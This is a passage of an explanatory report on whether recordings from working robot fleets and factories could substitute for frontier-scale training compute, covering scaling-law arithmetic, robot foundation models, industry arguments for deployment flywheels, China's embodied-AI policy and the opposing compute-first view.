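# Can data from working robots and factories replace frontier training compute?

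## What it would mean for operational data to replace compute

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a developer repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how far its output falls from the right answer, and changes the parameters slightly to shrink the error. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with about the most compute in use at the time, such as the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write, program and answer questions across most fields.

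Few organisations can afford a frontier training run, and large fleets of robots might offer an alternative. In fleet learning, a company with thousands of machines in warehouses and factories records what each one senses and does, pools the recordings, and retrains the model that the machines share. Supporters expect a data flywheel, a loop in which deployment yields data, the data improve the model, and the better model leads to more deployment. Some also expect such data to produce generally capable AI without the largest training runs. Others hold that general ability comes from training at frontier scale, and that recordings of routine work mainly make a system more reliable at that work. The dispute matters to anyone forecasting which companies or states will approach dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as advanced cyberattack, help with biological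 weapons or autonomous AI research.

### How developers train a robot model

Training data is easier to get for text than for robotics, which has no comparable public stock of data. A developer can show a model the beginning of an existing passage and have it predict what comes next, so one passage yields many examples with almost no extra work. Models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, that the biggest models now train on tens of trillions, and that the research group Epoch AI put the whole stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion.

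A robot training example has to come from a person or machine doing a task. Suppose a robot arm is folding a shirt. At each instant, the recording contains the camera images, the angles of the robot's joints, an instruction ("fold the shirt") and the movement that came next. The model predicts the movement from the rest, and training brings its prediction closer to the recorded movement. Researchers call the trained function a policy and write it a = π(o, l), where o is the observation, l the language instruction and a the action. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the format of a differs between datasets. An action may be stored as joint positions or as the gripper's position and orientation, and as either a target or a change from the current state. These differences are one reason why pooling data from different robots is harder than pooling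 web pages.

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded expert actions. The expert is usually a person controlling the robot directly, called teleoperation, which people also use to rescue a failed attempt. The recordings match the robot's real range of movement very closely because they come from that robot. But each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time, and operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of what they record ends up useful for training.

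Robots trained by imitation are also prone to compounding errors. A robot that drifts slightly off course reaches a situation that no demonstration covers, errs again, and drifts further. Most recent systems therefore predict a short sequence of movements at once, called an "action chunk". Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, credit action chunks with reducing how much errors compound.

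Reinforcement learning trains the model on the outcomes of its own attempts, which can provide very little information. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots did jobs such as brewing tea, which take three to five minutes, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. That single number does not show which of several thousand movements mattered, so the developers also train a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to turn out from a given situation. Training can then favour an action that leads to a better situation than expected, even if the tea is still minutes from ready.

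Developers train a robot foundation model on data from many tasks, and often many robots, then adapt it to new ones. The dominant type today is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its developers start with a model that has already learned from web data to relate images and text, then train it on robot recordings until it can turn images and an instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa find that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with frontier models. But a full count of a VLA's compute has to include the earlier training on web data.

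### Recordings of work and recordings made for training

Operational data are recordings that a machine produces while doing its ordinary paid work, including its failures and any human interventions. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes a fleet of warehouse robots that has logged over 500 million object-handling interactions, recording camera images, forces and vacuum pressure 30 times a second. Its developers trained on a selected 10 million of these interactions, or 2 per cent. Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots, trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of warehouse operation. Operational data can also cover movement without grasping. Amazon, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of mobile robots, trained its *DeepFleet* (2025) models on how such robots move around warehouse floors.

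Purpose-collected data are recordings that people make to train a model, by teleoperating robots, using handheld grippers or wearing cameras. Most of the large robot datasets in the research literature are of this kind. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of teleoperated recordings. Google's earlier RT-1 used about 130,000 recorded attempts from 13 robots. Collecting this data takes a lot of labour. *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids, and *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that China's robotics industry is mobilising large numbers of people for similar work.

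Treating data collected for training as if they were operational data makes the case for fleets look stronger than it is. When 10,000 hours of teleoperation improve a robot, the result supports the value of robot data, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of 10,000 hours from a packing line. The people who designed the teleoperation sessions could choose varied objects and rooms, while a packing line repeats whatever the customer pays for. Operational data from VLAs in particular are still rare. In July 2026, the warehouse-robot company Nomagic told Fortune (2026) that it was among the first in the world to run a VLA in live production.

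Some datasets are close to the line between operational and purpose-collected data. Egocentric-100K, which *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists among its sources of human video, holds 100,000 hours of factory recordings, largely without annotations. The factory work is real, but people do it and the recordings show no robot actions, so the dataset belongs with purpose-collected data. Fleet experiments are harder to classify. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the attempts of up to 96 robots on tasks such as packing phones, and calls this learning from deployment. Operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The robots acted on their own, so the data resembles operational data in the most important respect, but a working line does not normally have a person to reset the scene.

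### Two meanings of learning by doing

Economists had a theory of learning from production long before anybody retrained a robot. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build an airframe falls steadily as a plant builds more of them. According to *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*, the hours for the Nth airframe follow bN^(−1/3), where b is a constant, so the eighth airframe takes half the hours of the first and the thousandth takes a tenth. The economist Kenneth Arrow started from this finding in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, which treated experience as a source of technical progress. The same relation between unit cost and cumulative output is now called Wright's law and has long been used in industrial policy. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that people often read it as causal and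 use it to justify public support for an industry, on the grounds that more production will lower costs.

In machine learning, by contrast, learning by doing means that a developer updates a model's parameters by retraining it on recorded experience. Manufacturing costs can fall without this happening. A factory will probably build its hundred-thousandth robot arm cheaply, but that arm may run the same software as the first. A developer can also retrain a model on last month's failures without lowering the price of motors. Cheaper robots do help indirectly, because they allow larger fleets, which record more experience, but falling costs are not evidence that the model is becoming more capable.

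After reviewing theories of learning, Arrow concluded that learning comes from solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. His conclusion applies fairly well to operational data.

### What would count as substitution

Operational data substitute for compute if a developer who has them reaches the same general capability with less total training compute than a developer who lacks them, because the data are better. A robot company that uses little compute to build a narrow, reliable machine does not meet this definition, because the machine lacks that general capability. A company that adapts another developer's frontier model does not meet it either, because the total includes the compute used to train that model.

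General capability means breadth: how well a single model does across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, from programming, science and planning to controlling a machine it has not controlled before. This is different from reliability. If a packing robot goes from succeeding nine times in ten to ninety-nine times in a hundred, its owner makes much more money, but the model gains very little breadth. For operational data to replace compute, training on robot work has to improve performance on tasks that are not robot work, an effect researchers call transfer. The dangerous capabilities listed above are mostly in software, biology and research, which are very different from moving parcels.

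### Why more data usually needs more compute

The arithmetic of training is simple enough to do by hand. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it as follows. When a model with N parameters reads one token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens

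C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. Twice the data through the same model means twice the compute.

What the compute buys is a lower loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a lower loss means that the model gave the right token a higher probability. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. The best-known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

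L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text is close to the balance of size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Its size penalty is 0.16 and its data penalty is 0.28, which gives a loss of about 2.13. Training it on 2 trillion tokens instead takes ten times the compute and cuts the data penalty to 0.15, which lowers the loss to about 2.00. The probability the model typically gives the right token rises from about 12 per cent to 13.5 per cent. Unlimited text would eliminate the data penalty but leave the size penalty unchanged, so this model's loss cannot fall below about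 1.85.

| Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.93 | 2.01 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.85 | 1.98 |

The last column uses the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed the original data from a published plot and found that the 2022 fitting procedure had stopped too early. With these constants, the returns to extra data at a fixed model size run out even sooner.

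These figures describe text, for one family of models, in one period, so they are weak evidence about other settings. Even for language models, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula poorly predicts the loss of much larger runs, although *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it gives a sound balance between model size and data. Camera images and joint angles have different constants, and robot researchers fit separate curves for them.

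If compute is fixed, a developer who already has enough data to train a model of the right size gains nothing from more similar recordings, because no compute is left to train on them. Using them takes more compute, and the model must also grow to keep improving, which raises the compute needed per token. More data of the same kind therefore normally goes with more compute, and a company that doubles its fleet's recordings has, if anything, more reason to buy chips.

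### Three ways in which data could still save compute

The formula assumes that no token is repeated, that all tokens are equally informative, and that the data exist before the model does. Operational data could matter where those assumptions fail, by relieving a data shortage, by being more informative than other data, or by giving feedback on the model's own actions.

#### Relief from a data shortage

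A developer who runs out of new data can only train on the old data again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the Chinchilla formula to this case. As *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the result, up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but after that extra compute helps less and less. At that point, new data would keep the developer from wasting compute on repetition.

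Developers can also use extra compute to make up for scarce data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition, stronger safeguards against memorising, larger models and several models working together. Starting from 200 million tokens, it matched its baseline with 5.17 times less data. Fresh data would let a developer do the reverse and use less compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improved on such methods, though only with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

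Operational data can relieve a shortage only of the things they contain. Robot control has a severe shortage of recorded actions, so the argument is strong there. But data from parcel sorting, however plentiful, will not relieve a shortage of good mathematics or good code.

#### More informative data

Some recordings are far more useful for training per hour than others. In Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, co-founder of a Chinese company that operates robots in cities, said that driving 100 kilometres at noon on a road with almost no pedestrians may add almost nothing useful, while one plastic bag at a market crossing in the morning rush can reveal that laser and camera systems give conflicting readings of soft obstacles.

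In the formula, data that are k times as informative act like k times as many tokens. If k were 10, the 10-billion-parameter model above would reach a loss of 2.00 on 200 billion tokens, with a tenth of the compute. Researchers call this ratio a compute multiplier. A dataset with a multiplier of 2 gives the same performance with half the training compute. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) measured average multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 from choosing web text more carefully. An actor with a hundredth of a frontier developer's compute would need a multiplier of 100 across general tasks. Even that would not reduce the size penalty, because better data do not make up for a model being too small.

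How long such an advantage lasts depends on its source. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data choices that let a model reach the same performance sooner (acceleration) from those that raise the best performance it can reach (advancement). In the paper's theory and language-model experiments, advancement requires a correctable mismatch between what the model trains on and what its users want from it. Without one, the benefit of better-chosen data fades as the amount of training increases. There is an obvious mismatch when a web-trained model has to control a gripper, since web pages contain very little data on contact forces. It is much harder to name a mismatch in programming or biology that warehouse recordings would correct.

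In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on a pool of 670 million tokens of raw web text with training on five filtered versions of it. The filtered text did better when compute was limited, but the raw pool beat all five versions once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. The parallel with operational data is loose, because filtering only removes data, whereas a fleet adds them. Still, the result suggests that high-quality data are most valuable to developers who are short of compute, and that those developers should not expect to keep their advantage over a rival with plenty.

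#### Feedback on the model's own actions

A demonstration records an expert's actions, while a log from a robot running its own policy records the model's actions and their results. The log includes mistakes that no expert would make or think to demonstrate. No archive of text or human video can contain this information, because it depends on the particular model.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows how developers can use operational data without an expert standing by. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the policy more heavily on what the successful robots did at those moments, which focuses training on situations where the policy is weak. Wang and colleagues point out that pure imitation largely wastes partial progress and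 recoveries. Reinforcement learning also uses these, so it can extract more from the data.

Feedback of this kind is the best candidate for something a larger training run on existing data could not supply. As a substitute for frontier compute, though, it is limited to the tasks that working robots attempt, which are the ones somebody pays for. It also requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there are no successes to copy. The 96-robot experiment began with π0 and further training on human demonstrations and corrections, and the 16-robot experiment began with a pretrained VLA, so in both the feedback supplemented compute that developers had already used.

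## The case that deployment is the route to general ability

Some people who build robots think the shortage of physical data is severe enough to decide who leads in AI. They argue that nobody can download data about physical work because hardly anyone has recorded it, but working machines produce it as a by-product, and customers pay for the machines. In their view, a company that starts early gets more data, which improves its model and attracts more customers, and this data flywheel widens its lead over later entrants. Some supporters make the much larger claim that a model trained this way will become generally intelligent.

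Three people in the industry have publicly argued parts of this case. Evan Beard runs Standard Bots, which makes robot arms for factories. Bernt Børnich founded 1X, which makes a humanoid called NEO for people's homes. Sergey Levine is a robotics researcher and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which developed π0. All three have a commercial interest in the argument, and some take it further than others.

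### Data that nobody can download

Beard wrote up his case with the newsletter writer Packy McCormick in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026). They respond to the objection that physical data are not scarce because the internet holds a vast amount of video of people doing things. Beard grants that video teaches the order of steps, the path of a movement and what knobs and switches are for. But it leaves out mass, force, friction and stiffness, and two surfaces that look identical on camera can behave quite differently under a gripper. He cites experiments in which Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien showed more than 2,200 people instructional videos on skills such as juggling and moonwalking. The more people watched, the more confident they became, but their performance barely improved. The comparison with robots is only an analogy, since developers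 can train a model on video and robot data together, but it suggests that video alone is not enough.

Børnich has a different complaint about video. On the Moonshots Podcast (2025), he pointed out that video shows what happened but not what the person was trying to do or which actions they chose. A robot that reaches for a cup records the goal, the action and the result, so it can test its expectations against the world, which Børnich compares to the scientific method. He said that learning in the real world is the easier route for an engineer. He does not claim that intelligence requires a body, and said he had no rigorous proof of that.

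Developers also hope that simulation can replace real robots as a source of data, and Beard thinks it works well for walking. The physics of rigid bodies is manageable, a developer can easily write down a reward (distance covered, stability, energy used), and a simulated robot that falls over is trivial to reset. Factory work is much harder to simulate because it involves soft packaging, cables, liquids and tight tolerances. It is also hard to reduce a task like "make a sandwich" to a score. Beard would use simulation mainly after deployment, to recreate the rare failures that working robots run into and generate many more examples of them.

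Levine gives the argument its most general form in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. He compares what he calls surrogate data (simulation, human video and recordings from handheld grippers) to a spork, which does the job of neither a spoon nor a fork very well. Surrogate data help only with behaviour that the surrogate can show and the robot can carry out, and only where the model can't tell the surrogate from the real thing. A model that can tell them apart may learn one way of acting for the surrogate and another for the robot. More capable models are better at telling them apart, so the range of behaviour that surrogate data can help with shrinks as models improve. A developer can hide the difference from the model, but only by withholding information it could have used. Levine accepts surrogate data as a supplement to real robot data but not as a replacement.

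If Levine is right, larger training runs on existing video will not solve the problem, because larger models will make less use of the overlap. The argument's weak point is how much real-world experience a robot needs. Levine uses learning tennis as an analogy, and one reader replied that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and then adapt to real opponents. 1X's practice is closer to the reader's view. In a January 2026 press release, 1X described a model for NEO that starts from internet-scale video and is then fine-tuned on robot data.

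Levine's argument also gives little reason to prefer robot data from paid work, since teleoperated recordings like those behind π0 would meet its requirements too. Beard offers a further argument for operational data in particular.

### Customers who pay for the data

Robots working for customers earn money while they collect data that a company would otherwise have to pay to collect. By January 2026, Standard Bots had more than 300 robots with customers, including NASA and Lockheed Martin, and its annualized revenue at year-end was about $24 million. Beard says the gross profit on sales covers the cost of winning a customer within 60 days, so the company can expand its data collection almost as fast as it can build arms.

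The data come largely from failures. A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time at a job it does 1,000 times a day fails 50 times a day, which most factories would not tolerate. They need closer to 99.9 per cent, or one failure a day. Standard Bots installs the robot at 95 per cent anyway, and its staff take control remotely whenever the robot gets stuck. They finish the job for the customer, and the company keeps a recording of the correct action at the point where its model failed. Beard reports that failures then fall almost to zero within weeks. He gives no figures for particular tasks, so it is hard to know how typical this is.

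He thinks data from paid work is better as well as cheaper, for three reasons. First, it is diverse, because customers bring jobs that no researcher would invent, such as taking the temperature of a farm's cows. Second, it comes from the robot's own behaviour, including situations that a human demonstrator would never get into. Third, it arrives in a sensible order, because customers buy robots for jobs that the robots can nearly do. On the podcast Automated, Levine described a similar idea about which experience is useful, using the term "zone of proximal development" from child psychology, which refers to tasks that a learner can manage with some help.

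Beard also estimates, without offering a measurement, that a developer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much data if the recordings come from a different kind of robot. If this is even roughly right, a company with its own fleet has an enormous advantage on its own hardware. But the estimate is for one kind of arm doing one kind of job, and the company would need an advantage that holds across general tasks to catch up with a frontier developer.

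### How a lead might grow

The lead compounds only if learning one job makes the next one easier. Beard's example is driving screws. His robot moves the screwdriver around until it senses the tip drop into the slot, and adjusts if it slips. Once the model can do this, Standard Bots can sell robots for many jobs that involve screws, each of which adds its own variations. The company trains a shared base model on all its customers' data and adapts it to each job. Beard says only that "so far, it seems" every solved job makes similar ones easier.

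Rich Sutton made the best-known argument against this step-by-step approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat specialised ones. Beard replies that scale is no use without training data, which developers can get only through deployment. In his view, Tesla could bet on large neural networks for driving only because it had already sold the cars that collect the data. His argument puts deployment before compute but still leaves a role for compute.

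He has a fallback in case he is wrong. If several large laboratories solve robot control, their models will probably be about equally good, and the company with the customers can buy whichever is cheapest. That may well be sound business, but it would not replace compute, because the laboratories would still have to pay for it.

Levine thinks general-purpose robots are on the cusp of a "self-improvement flywheel", according to the description of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), which gives 2030 as his median estimate for robots that can run a household unaided. The abstract of his 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, is more measured. In it, he wrote that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations and that recent advances can let models use their own experience to "improve on the job". His Physical Intelligence colleagues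 Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg give priority to real-world deployment in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, but they also expect progress to come from scaling up both data and models.

Beard does not discuss a difficulty in his account. If the best data come from failures, a robot produces less of that data as it improves. The arm that needed 50 rescues a day at 95 per cent needs one at 99.9 per cent, so its most valuable data fall by a factor of 50 even though it does the same amount of work. A company can keep the loop going only by constantly moving its robots to unfamiliar jobs, because a larger fleet doing the same jobs will not be enough.

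### From more robots to general intelligence

Børnich makes the largest claim. He told the Moonshots Podcast that he sees 1X as racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the same range of mental abilities as a person, and that its robots exist to gather the data for AGI. He argued that humanoids make sense only at scale, because scale brings reliability, low cost and intelligence. He estimated that 10,000 robots recording for most of the day would gather more data than all the useful, non-duplicated video people upload to YouTube each day.

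He called this napkin maths. NEO runs for about four hours and takes about two to recharge, so it can be active for at most 16 hours a day, and 10,000 of them could record up to 160,000 hours a day. It is hard to check whether that is more than YouTube provides, because Børnich didn't say how much of YouTube he counts as useful. He also said that nobody yet knows exactly which data are most useful.

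Børnich's theory depends on the variety of the robots' work as well as the number of robots. "Intelligence comes from diversity," he said, and he had some evidence from 1X's own machines. In 2022 and 2023 the company put an earlier humanoid, EVE, to work in guarding and logistics. The robots stopped learning after about 20 hours if they were only moving an object from one place to another, and after 40 hours or more if they were patrolling a building and opening doors. Børnich, the most ambitious supporter of deployment, saw "no path" from such repetitive work to general intelligence, which is why 1X chose homes over car factories.

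Whether homes do better is an open question. Børnich said in August 2025 that 1X had seen no limit to the diversity of home data at its current scale, but the company had built only a little over 100 robots. He planned to reach a production rate of over 20,000 a year by the end of 2026. In January 2026, a 1X spokesperson declined to say how many customers had ordered or when the robots would ship, OODA Loop reported.

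Børnich does not seem to expect robot data to make large training runs unnecessary. In *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*, Koetsier reports his view that developers are wrong to treat robot data as an afterthought, and that "you can't fine-tune your way to AGI". If robot data belong in the main training run, developers still need that run, and adding the data makes it bigger. Børnich also looks forward to robots that build data centres and chip factories, which would increase the world's supply of compute.

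Beard's ambitions are narrower, and his evidence is better. He wants to reach what he calls "general economic usefulness" one job at a time. In his experience, a robot trained to fold shirts will cope with new shirts, tables and lighting, but fail when asked to hang up a jacket. He says that nobody has yet proved that robots can generalise well beyond their data. He also argues that the size of model a robot needs depends on how varied its work is, not on how much the work is worth, citing an Apple self-driving system that used 6 million parameters for planning and decisions. Standard Bots accordingly distils its large base model into small ones for particular jobs, none of which needs a model with general capability.

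### China's national version

China has more industrial robots than any other country, and many of its officials and scientists hope that putting AI into machines will lead to general ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that provinces are investing in local companies whose AI systems could learn from human workers on factory floors. It adds that leadership in the field could, "in theory", put China ahead in the race towards AGI.

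*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the fullest account of this hope. It concludes that China sees embodied AI, which is AI built into robots, vehicles and other physical systems, as a critical pathway to AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, wrote an article called "Embodied Intelligence Drives the Realization of AGI", and a national conference in March 2025 described embodied intelligence as an important technical path to AGI. City governments have also linked the two. Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI list embodied intelligence among the new paths to explore. A standards guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which is AGI.

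The central government's documents are less clear about whether embodied AI leads to AGI. Premier Li Qiang's work report of March 2025 and a Communist Party plenum that October both named embodied intelligence among several technologies to develop, but Hannas and colleagues quote no statement from either that it leads to AGI. In *Embodied AI*, a report for the China research institute MERICS, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) list AGI as only a possible benefit in policymakers' eyes, after economic growth and military power. They judge that the Party supports embodied AI because it sees AI as an economic input. Many leading Chinese scientists and some city governments seem to see embodied AI as a route to AGI, while the national leadership seems mainly to want productive factories.

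Hardly anyone in these documents proposes doing without large models. The industry ministry's 2023 guidance on humanoids called for a robot "brain" based on them. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, believes AGI can come from integrating large models with the physical world. Shanghai's 2025 list of AGI tasks begins with computing infrastructure for training embodied systems. Hannas and colleagues themselves warn that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that the research may only produce more useful robots.

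China's robotics effort is large, whatever its purpose. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes robotics central to the industrial system and directs AI research towards physical applications, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. MERICS reports that a new national venture fund and three regional ones have allocated 1 trillion yuan, or about €120 billion, to robotics and other emerging technologies over 20 years. In February 2025, Beijing's city government planned to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots by 2027, the same number as in Børnich's estimate.

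The state also supports centres where robots practise tasks to produce training data. MERICS describes large ones in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate data for start-ups. A state-backed centre in Shanghai aimed to collect 10 million physical data entries by the end of 2025. In March 2025, the robot maker AgiBot and its partners launched a centre in Wuhan that was to be the country's largest. All of this data is collected specifically for training. There would be much less need for such centres if China's factories were already producing good training data as a by-product of their work.

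### What two million industrial robots record

China had 2,027,000 industrial robots in operation in 2024 and installed 295,000 that year, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). That was 54 per cent of the 542,000 installed worldwide. In 2025 China installed 354,000, or 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Its share of all robots in use is smaller. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a world stock of 5 million in 2025, after growth of 9 per cent, which implies about 4.6 million in 2024 and a Chinese share of about 44 per cent.

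The IFR's headline totals do not separate robots that run a learned model from robots that replay a program, so they do not show how many robots learn. MERICS describes most of the robots in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines, very different from the embodied AI envisioned in the policies. Beard says that the vast majority of industrial robots everywhere work by motion replay, in which an engineer saves a series of positions and the robot moves through them the same way every time. Neither source gives a count of these robots.

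A log from a motion-replay robot is nearly worthless for training a policy. The policy has to learn how the right action depends on what the robot observes, and in motion replay the action does not depend on observations. The log just repeats the program, which the factory already has. Adding a camera would not help much, because the images would vary a little while the movements stayed the same, and a model trained on this data would learn to ignore the images. Many older robots also lack the sensing and real-time control of force that Beard considers essential for tasks beyond picking, placing and folding.

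Even if 99 per cent of China's robots replayed fixed programs, the other 1 per cent would come to about 20,000 machines, twice the number in Børnich's estimate. But those machines would belong to many factories, and MERICS notes that a lack of common standards makes robot datasets hard to share.

The better argument for China's advantage concerns the robots it has yet to install. At the 2025 rate, Chinese factories would install as many robots in six years as they had in 2024. If the new robots ran learned models and sent back their recordings for training, China could have a very large learning fleet by the early 2030s, in factories whose staff already know how to buy and maintain robots.

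Humanoids get most of the attention, but they are a long way from wide deployment. China made 12,800 in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world's total, compared with an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots. Many went to training centres and research laboratories. The consultancy APCO says China aims to have 10,000 in commercial use by the end of 2026. MERICS found in April that most were still in small trials at single sites, usually doing simple auxiliary tasks. They struggle with fine work such as assembling cables or inserting small parts, and many of the impressive videos show robots following a script or controlled by a human operator.

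Humanoids are also too expensive to spread without subsidies. A Chinese humanoid typically costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that, with annual labour costs of 80,000 yuan, it would have to cost 160,000 to pay for itself in two years. Guotai appears to assume that the robot replaces a whole worker, but the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. At that rate a robot working a single shift saves 40,000 yuan a year, and even one at the bottom of the price range would take seven and a half years to pay off. Some local governments offer discounts to buyers, which can put more robots into factories before they are worth their price, but the flywheel that Beard describes needs customers who buy robots because they do the job well enough.

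## The case that general ability comes from large-scale training

Beard wrote his essay against a belief in his own industry that robots will become useful in one giant leap. As McCormick and Beard describe it, with enough chips, data and researchers, robots will cross a threshold and then be able to walk into any room and do as they are told. *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* also rejects this belief but states it more fairly. In its version, larger models, larger datasets and more compute may produce broad ability at robot tasks, and a developer who starts from such a model may need much less data to adapt it to a particular job.

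The argument is that training on very varied data builds abilities that carry over into fields the model has hardly seen. A model with those abilities needs only a little physical data to control a particular robot. It then becomes reliable through reinforcement learning in simulation, which uses compute instead of real robots. If this is right, the developers with the most compute will have the best robot models too, and a fleet of robots will be worth less than its owner expects.

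Data still matter on this view. Potter quotes the writer Gwern, whose 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributed intelligence to simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at enormous scale. The disagreement with Børnich and Beard is mostly about where that diverse experience will come from and whether paid work can supply it.

### The bitter lesson

The usual historical support is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that this helped for a while and then held them back. Search and learning eventually won because they kept improving as computation became cheaper. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go 20 years later.

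"The Bitter Lesson" is weaker evidence against robot fleets than it may seem. Sutton was criticising the practice of writing human knowledge into programs, and he favoured methods that learn, which include learning from a log of a robot's failures. Computers can also simulate chess and Go exactly, so a developer with more compute immediately gets more experience. A robot developer needs more robots to get more experience, unless a simulator is good enough to replace them. Much of the case for putting compute first therefore depends on simulation.

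### A little robot data on top of broad training

The roboticist Eric Jang now thinks that a developer can train on a broad field to "learn intelligence", then use a small amount of robot data from the target field to teach control. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, Jang (2026) recalls that he used to believe, as Børnich does, that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes.

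What surprised him is how different X and Y can be. In 2023, X was teleoperation of other robots. By 2025 it included recordings from handheld grippers, and by 2026 video from cameras that people wear. Jang gives rough amounts for the data that robotics companies now use:

| Data | Rough amount in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Video from worn cameras | Millions of hours |
| Handheld grippers | Hundreds of thousands of hours |
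| Teleoperated robots, often of several types | Tens of thousands of hours |
| High-quality demonstrations on the particular robot | Under ten hours |

The table has no row for operational data. But people had to collect all the data in it, and collecting millions of hours of worn-camera video takes a great deal of work. Jang's evidence therefore better supports the claim that a developer can manage without a working fleet than the claim that compute is what matters, although he also believes that "capability tracks compute" across AI as a whole.

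Physical Intelligence has made a similar bet since its first model, π0. When it introduced π0, the company predicted that a generalist model would need only modest data for each new task, and pointed out that general language models had already overtaken specialised ones. Its later model, π0.7, seems to support this. The company reports that this one model matches the speed and robustness of specialist models it had tuned separately with reinforcement learning, and can recombine skills to do new tasks. π0.7 also benefits from Google's training compute, since it is built on Google's Gemma3 language model, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

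Another Physical Intelligence result supports both sides. Human video roughly doubled performance on tasks where robot data were limited, but this benefit emerged only as the company trained on more robot data. Broad training let the model learn from a cheaper source, but that training was itself on robot data.

### Vedder's comparison with language models

Kyle Vedder, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, set out the argument in detail in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026). He predicts that robotics will follow the same path as language models, so most of his case depends on why that path worked.

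From GPT-2 in 2019 onwards, developers trained larger models on more web text with the same objective, predicting the next token. This kept working because almost every new page, after deduplication, contained something new, even if only a new kind of typing error, so memorising earlier text was not enough to predict it. Vedder calls the crawling of the web a "Novelty Pump".

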